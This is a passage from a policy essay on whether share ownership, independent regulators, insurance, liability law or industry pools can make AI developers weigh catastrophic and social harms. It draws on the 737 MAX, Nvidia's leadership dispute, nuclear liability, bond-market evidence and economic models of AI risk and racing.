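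The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft to Boeing employees. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing gave a flight-control system more power to push the nose down, and key FAA staff didn't know the extent of the change. Crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

The FAA delegated work to Boeing partly because Boeing had more engineers and knew the aircraft better. Governments have the same reasons to leave AI testing to developers and their chosen evaluators. Delegation can work for routine checks, but where a failure would be dangerous, the regulator needs its own people who can repeat the work. It also needs to be told about later changes, because a developer can alter a model after an evaluator has tested it, just as Boeing altered its software.

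### Objections to powerful regulators

A regulator will know less than the companies and pay its staff less. Embedding staff in the companies reduces the gap in knowledge, and a levy could reduce the gap in pay. Anthropic and OpenAI together were selling at a rate of about $120 billion a year in the autumn. A levy of 0.1 percent of sales would raise $120 million, enough for 240 people at $500,000 each. That pay still couldn't match the value of an early employee's shares, so the regulator would have to rely partly on people who care more about the work than about becoming very rich.

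Those people may also hope to work for a developer later, or come to see the world as its managers do. Economists call this capture. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest fixed terms, a waiting period before anyone moves to a developer, and a published record of the supervisor's decisions, including those not to act. They admit that these measures would only reduce the dependence and make it easier to see.

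Regulating across borders is harder. The EU can keep a model out of Europe but cannot inspect a data centre in Texas without cooperation, and Trump has accused it of using its technology laws to target American companies. Belfield proposes barring countries without a certified regulatory system from importing advanced chips. That might work while a few companies dominate the supply of chips, but it would also need American support.

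A new government can undo its predecessor's rules. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked the Biden executive order that created the reporting duty for large training runs, which Belfield had hoped to build on. Statutes and compulsory levies are harder to reverse. Having several regulators also helps, because a change of government in Washington does not repeal the laws of New York or the EU. Some places have commissioners who speak for future generations, but they mostly advise.

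A regulator that gains nothing from success may be too cautious. Everyone will know to blame it if it approves a model that helps to kill people, but patients who die waiting for a drug may never learn that it delayed a model that would have helped to find one. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge officials by whether they weighed the evidence properly rather than by the outcome, and they want stops to be short and open to appeal. A legislature could also make the regulator publish an estimate of the harm each delay causes. It could even pay officials a bonus when developers do well, but that would again give them a reason to worry about the share price.

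## Does a financial stake make an institution a better monitor?

Advocates of ownership argue that people watch a company more closely when they have money in it. Those who prefer regulators that own no shares reply that the same money gives a monitor a reason to overlook danger. Which effect is stronger depends on how the holder's share of any harm compares with its share of the gain.

### When a holder says yes

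The universal owner's test also works for other holders, and for harm that may not happen. As before, $G$ is what a release adds to the developer's value and $s$ is the holder's share of it. The release has a probability $p$ of causing harm $H$ to people outside the company, and the holder bears a fraction $e$ of that harm. If it thinks only of its own money, it approves the release when

$$sG > e\,p\,H.$$

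If the gain is $100 billion and there is a 5 percent probability of $4,000 billion in harm, the expected harm is $200 billion. That is twice the gain, so society as a whole should refuse. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Who decides | Its part of the gain | Expected harm it counts | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
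| Society as a whole | 100 | 200 | Refuse |
| Founder with 2% of the developer and no other investments | 2 | About 0 | Approve |
| Universal owner with 1% of everything | 1 | 2 | Refuse |
| The same owner, if a quarter of the harm reaches its portfolio | 1 | 0.5 | Approve |
| Government with a 5% stake | 5 | 6 | Refuse |
| Government with a 50% stake | 50 | 6 | Approve |
| Regulator with no stake | 0 | More than 0 | Refuse |

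The government in the example bears 30 percent of the harm, through disaster relief, lost taxes and angry voters. But it counts that share at only a tenth of its full value, because much of the harm may come after the next election. The harm it counts is therefore 3 percent of $200 billion, or $6 billion, so the government changes its mind once its stake passes 6 percent.

Dividing both sides of the rule by $eG$ gives $s/e > pH/G$. The owner's choice therefore depends on its share of the gain relative to its share of the harm, not on the size of its stake alone. An owner with equal shares of the gain and the harm makes the same choice as society, whether it owns 1 percent or 20 percent. If it buys more of the developer without taking on more of the harm, its judgement gets worse. Shares can improve the judgement of a holder that is too cautious, such as the regulator in the last row, which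 would refuse a release worth $100 billion even if the expected harm were $1 million. Real regulators are rarely this extreme, because they have legal duties and consciences.

A monitor also has to find out what $p$ is. Suppose one model in twenty is dangerous and a perfect test could identify it. Without the test, the universal owner that bears its full 1 percent of the harm refuses every release. With the test, it can approve 19 out of 20 and gain $1 billion from each, so the test is worth an average of $950 million per model. The founder would release the model whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing to her. The regulator has no financial reason to pay for it either. A stake can give an owner a reason to test for danger, but only if the owner would lose enough from the harm to block a release when the test finds it.

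### Governments that police governments

A government that owned part of a developer would also enforce the rules on it. Public bodies in the United States have long had to obey rules that other public bodies enforce, and they have sometimes avoided those rules. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, wanted to build the Tellico Dam, it lost a series of court decisions over environmental law and then got an exemption from Congress.

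In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) tested whether such cases are typical. They expected public bodies to break rules more often than private companies because a public manager has to persuade politicians to pay for compliance, while a company can often pass the cost on to customers. They also expected regulators to go easier on public bodies. A fine on a public hospital takes money from the people the regulator is supposed to protect, and no regulator can credibly threaten to close a town's only water supplier.

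They compared public and private facilities of the same kind. The Clean Air Act records covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. The Safe Drinking Water Act records covered 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. They controlled for factors such as facility size, local incomes and differences between states.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
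| --- | --- |
| Breaking clean air rules | 9% more likely |
| Serious or persistent clean air violations | 20% more likely |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more |
| Failures to test or report water quality | 29% more |
| Fine after a clean air violation | About 20% less likely |
| Any penalty after a clean air violation | 1% less likely, not statistically significant |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely, not statistically significant |

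The clean air differences are small in absolute terms. Only about 11 percent of the plants and hospitals broke the rules in a typical year, and 5 percent committed serious violations, so public ownership added roughly one percentage point to each rate. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large facility, the difference in compliance was also no longer statistically significant.

The evidence from water pollution is more mixed. The economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson studied 2,515 facilities in six states between 1997 and 2016, according to the University of Kansas's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*. Municipal sewage plants broke discharge limits more often than private facilities, but regulators also took action against the sewage plants more often. Other public facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, broke the limits less often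 than private ones. After a penalty, public facilities reduced their violations, while private ones showed no measurable change.

These studies offer little evidence on whether OpenAI would obey the law if the government owned 5 percent of it, because it would still be a private company with paying customers. The finding on fines is more relevant. Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, while state and federal agencies enforced the rules. The regulators usually had no money of their own at stake, but they still seem to have been reluctant to fine them. A federal regulator might be more reluctant if a large fine also reduced the value of the Treasury's shares.

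### Paid to approve

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly warned Sam Altman not to release the model without approval. Six days after the delay, news came out that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* noted that the government would then have "a vested interest" when deciding whether to limit an OpenAI release.

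The timing is weak evidence, because Altman had first raised the idea in early 2025. The potential loss would also be small for a government. If delaying a model reduced OpenAI's value by 2 percent, a 5 percent stake would lose about $850 million at the valuation of the time, which is less than the federal government spends in an hour and a half.

The 21 percent tax on profits already gives the government a much larger interest in the company. If the example counted that revenue, the government would approve the release by about 21 to 6 even without owning any shares. But tax revenue arrives over many years and mixes with other revenue in the budget. Shares have a daily price, and a president can boast about them, as Donald Trump has about Intel. The political effect of a stake could therefore be much bigger than its effect on the budget.

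The US government's deal with the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD is a clearer example of a regulator with a financial interest in its own approvals. In August 2025 the companies agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licences. The government therefore gets $150 million if it approves $1 billion of sales, and nothing if it refuses because the chips might help China's army.

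### Eleven days at Nvidia

On 11 November 2026, Nvidia's board accepted the resignation of Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive. He had admitted to an affair, and US officials suspected that a businesswoman with whom he had reportedly had a relationship was spying for China. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* reports that Huang has said he does not believe she was a Chinese intelligence asset and denies giving her confidential information. China denies that she was a spy, and the Justice Department said in November that it had not reached a conclusion.

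On 17 November, Nvidia's chairman said the directors did not intend to bring Huang back. Five days later they voted unanimously to do so, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*. Trump had lobbied them, and told CNBC, "I convinced them" (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026, *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*). Federal investigations were still open when the board said that input from senior government officials had made it confident Huang's return posed no risk to national security.

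Nvidia's shares rose 31 percent the next day and the main US share index rose 4.7 percent. Asked whether the stock market had influenced him, Trump said "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term" (Romm, Ember and Smith, *Jensen Huang's return shows the lengths Trump will go*). They also report that Trump suggested Tim Cook, the former Apple chief executive, for the job when Huang resigned, and pressed harder for Huang as the market fell. A week later, Trump claimed to have prevented a market collapse (Casiano and Sorace, 2026, *Trump says he averted 'market collapse' by pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang*).

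The government had announced no stake in Nvidia. It had an interest in the company because Nvidia was important to the stock market, making up about 8 percent of the main index in October, according to Common Dreams (2026). Trump also had a personal interest. Madhani and Rugaber report that he held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia investments at the end of 2025. *Chips too big to fail* (2026), a column in The Korea Times, puts his gain from Huang's return at up to $15 million.

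Trump had other reasons too. He worried that a Chinese company might hire Huang, and many of Nvidia's employees and shareholders also wanted him back. Still, the dispute shows a president pressuring a board, partly to protect share prices, while his administration was investigating matters that involved the company. It doesn't show how Washington would treat a dangerous model, because the dispute was about who should run a chipmaker.

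The effect on other officials may matter more for safety. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had called for a new chief executive from outside Nvidia but softened his position the day before the announcement. Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt (2026), in *Too big to fail*, report that Huang's opponents in the administration now risk a backlash from Trump. An official who wants to restrict Nvidia's exports can feel that pressure without owning its shares.

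In December, Trump was privately considering a government stake in Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*, which cites the news site Semafor. The episode suggests that the government would not be neutral even without a stake, but buying shares would give it one more reason to protect Nvidia's share price.

Some House Democrats have drafted a resolution against bailing out AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. The resolution would not bind Congress, and it focuses on public funds and special regulatory help for failing companies, whereas Trump supported Nvidia's share price with phone calls and assurances.

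### Insurers, who only pay

An insurer's incentives are nearly the opposite of a shareholder's. It receives a fixed premium, pays for losses up to a limit and gets nothing extra if the model makes billions. If the law required the developer in the example to insure all $4,000 billion of possible harm, the premium would be at least $200 billion. The release is worth only $100 billion to the developer, so it would cancel it. Full compulsory insurance would therefore give the result society wants, provided that insurers could estimate the risk. But if the developer only had to insure $1 billion, a fair premium would be $50 million, and the developer would pay it and release the model.

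Insurers sometimes make their customers safer. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, in "Outsourcing Regulation" (2012), argue that insurers can often regulate as well as governments do. Insurers can charge careless customers more, refuse to cover them, advise them on safety and study what causes accidents, and they lose money if they do these things badly.

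In "The Limits of Regulation by Insurance" (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that insurers often have neither the information nor the incentive to reduce risk. If an insurer pays for research into safer AI, its competitors may copy the results. An insurer can also protect itself without making the customer safer, by raising the price, lowering the coverage limit or excluding the risk. Cyber insurance partly supports their argument. For years insurers sold it mainly on the basis of questionnaires, and many demanded stronger login security only after ransomware had cost them a lot of money.

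So far, AI insurance fits Abraham and Schwarcz's argument better. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts insurance forms, to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. An insurer that excludes generative AI has no reason to inspect a model.

A few specialists are doing what Ben-Shahar and Logue would hope for. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in 2025, wrote a safety standard for AI agents and has auditors check whether customers meet it before arranging cover. It announced policies of up to $50 million, which might be enough for a business whose chatbot gives customers bad advice. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would cover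 less than a ten-thousandth of the harm in the example.

### More harm than anyone can pay for

Liability law could in theory make shareholders good monitors. If a developer had to pay for all the harm its models caused, each shareholder would bear the same fraction of the harm as of the gain. Even the founder with 2 percent would weigh $4 billion of expected harm against her $2 billion gain and refuse the release.

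But nobody can pay more than they have. As Steven Shavell described in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986), people who couldn't pay for the damage they might do have too little reason to prevent it or to buy insurance against it.

Suppose the developer is worth $1,000 billion before the release. If all goes well, it will be worth $1,100 billion, and if the harm occurs, it will go bankrupt. With a 95 percent chance of success, its expected value after the release is $1,045 billion, so its shareholders approve. They would also approve if the harm were $40,000 billion, because they can lose only what the company is worth. They would refuse only if the developer were already worth more than $1,900 billion and stood to gain the same $100 billion.

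Insurers, too, can pay only as much as they have. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion of capital between them, and they also need it for hurricanes and earthquakes, so they could not pay $4 trillion even if a law required it.

A large stake gives people a reason to estimate risk carefully, but there is some evidence from banks that it doesn't make them good at it. In "Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis" (2011), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that banks did no better in the 2008 crisis when their chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders, and some of those banks may have done worse. The executives lost a lot of their own money, so they had probably misjudged the danger rather than knowingly passed it on to others.

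The 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster left the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owing more than it could pay. Japanese law made TEPCO liable without limit but had required only ¥120 billion of cover for the site. By 2016 the government estimated the total cost at ¥21.5 trillion, about 180 times the required cover. The state advanced money for compensation and took a majority of TEPCO's voting rights in 2012.

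The Japanese government then had a financial interest in restarting TEPCO's other reactors, since their earnings would help pay the bill. But Japan had also created a separate Nuclear Regulation Authority, which barred TEPCO from running its largest plant in 2021 because of security failures and kept the ban for more than two years. This is only one case, but it suggests that a state can own a company and still regulate it strictly if the regulator is independent of the officials who manage the shares.

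### Making small accidents expensive

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, tries to address the judgment-proof problem in "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024). He would make developers pay for certain AI harms even if nobody could prove negligence. When a model causes an accident that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen. Developers would also have to carry insurance so that there would be money to pay the damages.

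Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion. Courts could never collect that amount after the catastrophe, so they would have to collect it after the smaller accident. Since that accident has only a 1 percent chance of happening, they would have to add $100 billion to the damages.

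This would give shareholders and insurers a strong reason to worry about near misses. But the punitive damages in the example are a thousand times the actual loss, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the loss would be constitutional. A legislature might be able to write a penalty that avoids this limit. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, with experts on each side giving very different numbers. Finally, the plan depends on small accidents coming first, because nobody will have paid any damages in advance if the first serious failure is the catastrophe.

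### Nuclear plants that insure each other

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Private insurers would cover only a small part of the costs of a possible disaster, and companies didn't want to build reactors without more coverage. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the companies' liability and had the government cover much of the risk.

Congress later replaced most of the government's part with a pool. Operators now buy $500 million of private insurance for each nuclear site. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do. The cap leaves the judgment-proof problem in place for the worst accidents, and the public bears the remaining losses.

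The pool gives each company a financial reason to care whether the others run their reactors safely. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams inspect plants and compare them. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because one company's accident could ruin them all.

A pool could do the same for AI. If the five American developers each promised $100 billion towards the harm from a catastrophe caused by any one of them, the pool would cover $500 billion, or an eighth of the harm in the example. Anthropic would then have a good reason to ask how xAI tests its models, and the expertise to understand the answer. But competitors might use inspections to learn each other's secrets, or set the entry fee so high that no new developer could join.

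Pressure from other companies may also fail without a regulator behind it. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The institute then sent the owner's directors a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left.

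## Harms that a portfolio cannot offset

Shares, insurance policies and the nuclear operators' pool all pay out after something has gone wrong. How much that helps depends on whether the money arrives, and on whether it is any use to the person who gets it. Financial economists have a formula that combines the two:

$$V = \sum_s p_s\, m_s\, x_s.$$

$V$ is what an asset is worth today, and the sum runs over every possible future $s$. $p$ is the probability of that future, and $x$ is what the asset pays in it. $m$ is the value of one more dollar in that future compared with a dollar today, and it is higher the poorer the owner would be then.

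### Three bad futures for the translator

Suppose the translator is looking ten years ahead and can buy either an AI share or a bond that promises $100. Economists often assume that someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar a quarter as much. On that assumption, $m$ is about 0.7 in an ordinary future where she consumes a fifth more than today, and about 2 in a bad one where she consumes 30 percent less. The probabilities are only illustrative.

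| Future | $p$ | $m$ | Share pays | Adds to share's value | Adds to bond's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary growth | 0.70 | 0.7 | $100 | $49 | $49 |
| AI booms and wages fall | 0.10 | 2 | $200 | $40 | $20 |
| AI shares crash in a recession | 0.15 | 2 | $20 | $6 | $30 |
| Markets and most people are gone | 0.05 | 0 for the dead, high for survivors | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | $95 | $99 |

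When AI booms and wages fall, the share pays the most just when she needs money, as its supporters promise. That is why this future provides $40 of the share's $95 value despite having only a 10 percent chance. In the recession she needs money just as badly, but the share pays almost nothing, so she would have been better off with the bond.

Neither asset helps in the last future. A few survivors might value a dollar's worth of food very highly, but there would be no company to pay them and no market to sell in. If everyone is dead, $m$ is zero. Andrews and Farboodi point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that $m$ could also be zero in a paradise where everyone already has all they want.

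If the chance of the last future doubles to 10 percent and the chance of ordinary growth falls by the same five percentage points, the share and the bond each lose $3.50 in value. She cannot buy a hedge against catastrophe, which would have to gain value as catastrophe became more likely.

Buying the share changes how much money she has in each future, but not the probability $p$ of any of them. She can use the hedge ratio to work out how many shares to hold, but that calculation also takes the probabilities as given. A hedge can compensate people who survive in a working economy, but it does not prevent the harm.

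### What interest rates might reveal

When the chance of catastrophe doubles, the translator's bond falls from $99 to $95.50, so its yield rises from about 0.1 to 0.5 percent a year. If enough investors shared her fear, interest rates would rise.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, a preliminary paper, develop this idea. They start from a standard equation for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

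$$r = \rho + \frac{g}{\sigma}.$$

Here $g$ is the growth of consumption and $\rho$ is people's impatience, including the chance that they won't live to spend their savings. $\sigma$ measures how willing they are to shift spending between years. If $\rho$ is 1 percent and $\sigma$ is 1, growth of 1 percent a year gives a real interest rate of 2 percent. Growth of 30 percent, which the paper uses to define a successful AI revolution, would give 31 percent. A yearly extinction risk of 1 percent would add about one point through $\rho$. People have less reason to save if they expect to be very rich or dead, so either expectation should raise long-term rates.

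Chow and his co-authors tested the growth half of this with inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts from many countries. On average, a rise of one percentage point in expected growth went with a rise of about half a point in real rates. The relationship was fairly consistent, but expected growth explained at most about a quarter of the variation in rates, and often much less. For extinction, they had to rely on studies of individual deaths. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but neither tests how markets price the risk of human extinction.

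In an earlier online post, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either AI would not transform the world within that time or markets were badly wrong. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth.

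Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields before and after 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. If releases had no effect on yields, a result as strong as the one for those 17 would occur less than 1 percent of the time when measured over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, and about 4 percent of the time when measured over 30 days.

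In the simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or else lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, extinction or paradise, by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd if better AI models had made investors think extinction less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also test whether extreme outcomes could fully explain the result. An ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond due on the same day would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in its probability should move both prices in the same proportion. The ratio between the two prices changed for long-term bonds, so investors must also have changed their expectations about futures in which humanity survives.

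There are other explanations for falling yields. Good news about AI could make the owners of risky assets richer while the people who buy safe bonds expect to consume less, which would fit the translator's first bad future. Rich households might also save much of what they gain from AI, partly in bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* doubts that falling yields mean lower hopes for growth, and related work by two of the same economists suggests that AI could improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The type of release may matter too, because *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields rose around the release of models that anyone could download.

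Even a large rise in interest rates would be hard to interpret. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over workers' labour and the income goes to households in proportion to their wealth. In the model, the expectation of this change raises rates well before it happens, even with no danger of extinction.

Share prices are a worse warning. They rise with hopes of profit and fall with fears of disaster, and the two can cancel out. Faster growth also raises the interest rate that investors use to discount future profits. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the rate rises by more than growth does, so news of faster growth can lower share prices. And a trader who correctly predicts extinction makes money only if other investors come to agree before it happens. A board that relies on its share price to reveal a catastrophic risk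 may therefore act too late.

### How much is survival worth?

If markets don't put a usable price on catastrophe, economists can try to calculate one. Stanford economist Charles Jones has asked how much risk people should accept in return for faster growth and how much they should spend to reduce that risk.

His "The AI Dilemma" (2024) considered AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year but brings a one-time risk of killing everyone. He found that people might reasonably accept quite a large risk if AI also lowered their ordinary risk of dying. A rough calculation shows why longer lives matter. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which for an average 40-year-old is around 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 years of consumption for each year she has left. If the value of extra consumption falls as fast for her as for the translator, even unlimited riches would raise the value of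 each year only from 4.5 to 5.5. For those riches, she should accept a risk of death of up to $1 - 4.5/5.5$, or about 18 percent. If AI doubled her remaining years but made her no richer, she should accept up to 50 percent.

That is one average person's answer, but a developer would impose the risk on everyone, including people who would refuse any such gamble. The calculation also assumes that the alternative is no progress. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds economic growth without advanced AI and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risks.

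Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build advanced AI. He begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of them. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than GDP per person of about $85,000.

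Money can only remove some of the risk, and perhaps not much of it. In his main case, the chance of extinction is 1 percent, once, at the end of the next ten years. Unlimited spending could eliminate half of that, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. He gives no weight to people who are not yet born. In ten years, the average person's remaining life will be worth about 120 years of today's consumption, so removing the removable half of the risk is worth

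$$0.01 \times 0.5 \times 120 = 0.6$$

years of GDP. By his approximation, the first dollar of spending brings about three dollars of benefit. Each further dollar does less, and the best amount turns out to be 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. That would reduce the risk only from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

| Change to Jones's main case | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15.8 |
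| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| Count one future generation, as large as today's | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The average recommended spending was 8.1 percent of GDP, and about two-thirds of the simulations supported spending at least 1 percent. But a third of them supported spending nothing, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. The model's weak point is that its precise percentages depend on a guess about how much safety a trillion dollars would buy, which nobody knows.

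Even so, 1 percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, more than ten times the $25 billion total that the OpenAI Foundation has promised for health and resilience. Shareholders would not choose to spend nearly that much, since most of the benefit would go to other people. Governments have a weaker version of the same problem. Every country gains if one of them makes extinction less likely, so each has a reason to let the others pay, as the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) explains. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research, which would not require anyone to own shares.

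### Racing for a prize nobody should want

Competition can lead developers to risk human extinction even though their owners would die too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race to build AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

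An example much simpler than their model shows how that can be rational. Two developers can each race or hold back. If either builds AGI, there is a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each developer loses 400. Otherwise the winner gains 100. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

| One developer's expected result | Competitor races | Competitor holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
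| It races | −85 | −50 |
| It holds back | −120 | 0 |

A developer that wins the race expects to lose 50. But if its competitor is going to race anyway, holding back is worse than racing, because the developer faces the same catastrophe and gives up its chance of the prize. If each were sure the other would hold back, neither would race.

A universal owner with shares in both developers would expect to lose 170 whichever one built AGI. It would want both to stop but lack the votes to stop either. The example also assumes that owners bear the whole loss of 400. *The Suicide Region* (2025), which models a similar race, concludes that such a race will stop only if developers bear the cost of ruin, and calculates how much liability that would take. But owners can lose only what their shares are worth, so the race may look profitable to them even when counting the whole loss would make it unprofitable.

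In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, splitting the same resources among more firms increases total speed and makes AGI more dangerous once it arrives. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public developer could each help in some circumstances. Some of these involve ownership, but they work by changing which developers race and how fast, and spreading the same companies' shares among more people would change neither.

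### Richer and less free

The harms discussed so far could all be given a dollar value, even if nobody could pay it, but some losses are hard to put into the formula at all. Suppose AI makes the translator's country rich and a public fund pays her $50,000 a year. Suppose also that the government uses AI to decide who may travel, publish or run for office, and she cannot appeal. She would be richer than before, but she could no longer do much about how others treat her.

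Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed's "Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability" (1972) distinguishes three kinds of legal protection. The law protects a house with a property rule, so nobody can take it without the owner's consent. It often protects a car's bumper with a liability rule, so whoever dents it must pay afterwards. Inalienability means that a person may not sell something, such as a vote, even if she wants to. One reason for banning the sale of votes is that it would hurt other voters, because a rich buyer could collect enough votes to rule them.

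Relying on dividends to make up for lost rights treats those rights as something others may damage as long as they pay for it. US federal law allows courts to award up to $50,000 for each year of wrongful imprisonment, and a person who has just been released may badly need the money. But being willing to pay that amount does not entitle the government to lock up an innocent person. The payment is a poor substitute for the right, which should have prevented the imprisonment.

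Dividends also depend on the people in power. In 1972 Idi Amin expelled most of Uganda's Asian minority, many of whom owned businesses, and his government took over what they left behind. They had too little political power to protect their property. In the formula, this kind of harm can reduce $x$ to zero, just as a market crash can. If the government turned against the translator, it could stop paying her dividend when she needed it most.

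A public fund might weaken citizens' political power. A government that relies on income tax needs people to work and cooperate, and it would need them much less if it relied on the profits of five AI companies. Michael Ross's "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001) found that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and suggested that low taxes and generous public spending reduced the pressure for accountability. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011, after studying countries over a much longer period and finding no general tendency for oil to cause dictatorship. Norway and Alaska had working elections before they had oil funds, and kept those elections afterward. That suggests a fund is fairly safe where citizens already have power, but it is unlikely to give power to people who have none.

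Shareholder votes are also a poor substitute for political votes. Companies normally give one vote per share, so large shareholders have more say than small ones and people without shares have none. Many people whom AI could harm own no shares, including most people in poor countries. People who aren't born yet own nothing and, as the Treasury lecture points out, cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue.

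A fund such as Norway's can save money for later generations, but extinction would leave no one to benefit from it. Philosophers disagree about whether extinction would also wrong the people who would otherwise have lived. Ordinary financial discounting gives those in the distant future almost no weight, without addressing that question. At 5 percent a year, one life today counts for more than 8 billion lives in 500 years. Few people would defend that as a moral view, but a fund that discounts everything at market interest rates follows it in practice.

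### In defence of pricing deaths

Someone who works on road safety might object that regulators routinely put a monetary value on deaths. If they refused, deaths would often count as zero in cost-benefit analyses, and dangerous roads would stay dangerous.

This is a good reply, and it applies more widely than people who dislike such prices tend to admit. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending to prevent catastrophes, including AI disasters, without any special concern for the far future. If the law allows it, a regulator can also count the death of someone abroad or someone with no savings, whereas a share price reflects such a death only if the company will have to pay for it.

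But the $10 million figure is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If people will pay $10,000 each to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, economists multiply by 1,000 and call the result the value of a statistical life. It doesn't follow that a person would accept $10 million to die tomorrow, since she couldn't spend it. The figure is useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention, but it isn't evidence that a payment afterwards makes up for a death.

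Rights are harder to price, partly because a rich person can offer more than a poor one to keep the same freedom. The US Justice Department partly addressed this problem when it issued rules against prison rape in 2012. It said that some of the benefits, such as dignity, could not be fully expressed in money, but it estimated the cost of the rules and asked how many assaults they would have to prevent to be worth it. A regulator could treat AI surveillance similarly, by asking how likely abuse would have to be to justify an expensive safeguard. This would account for the harm without treating the resulting figure as a price at which people could sell their rights.

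### What ownership can supply

The table compares what owning shares in AI developers can do about each of the five harms. Compensation means money for the people harmed, prevention means making the harm less likely, and voice means giving those people a say beforehand.

| Harm | Compensation | Prevention | Voice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost wages and tax revenue | Yes, if developers profit and the people harmed hold shares | Little; owners may gain from replacing workers | Little; workers' funds have few votes at the leading developers |
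| Market crash | No; the shares fall too | Some; diversified owners have reason to oppose reckless borrowing | Some for savers, through their funds; none for people who only lose their jobs |
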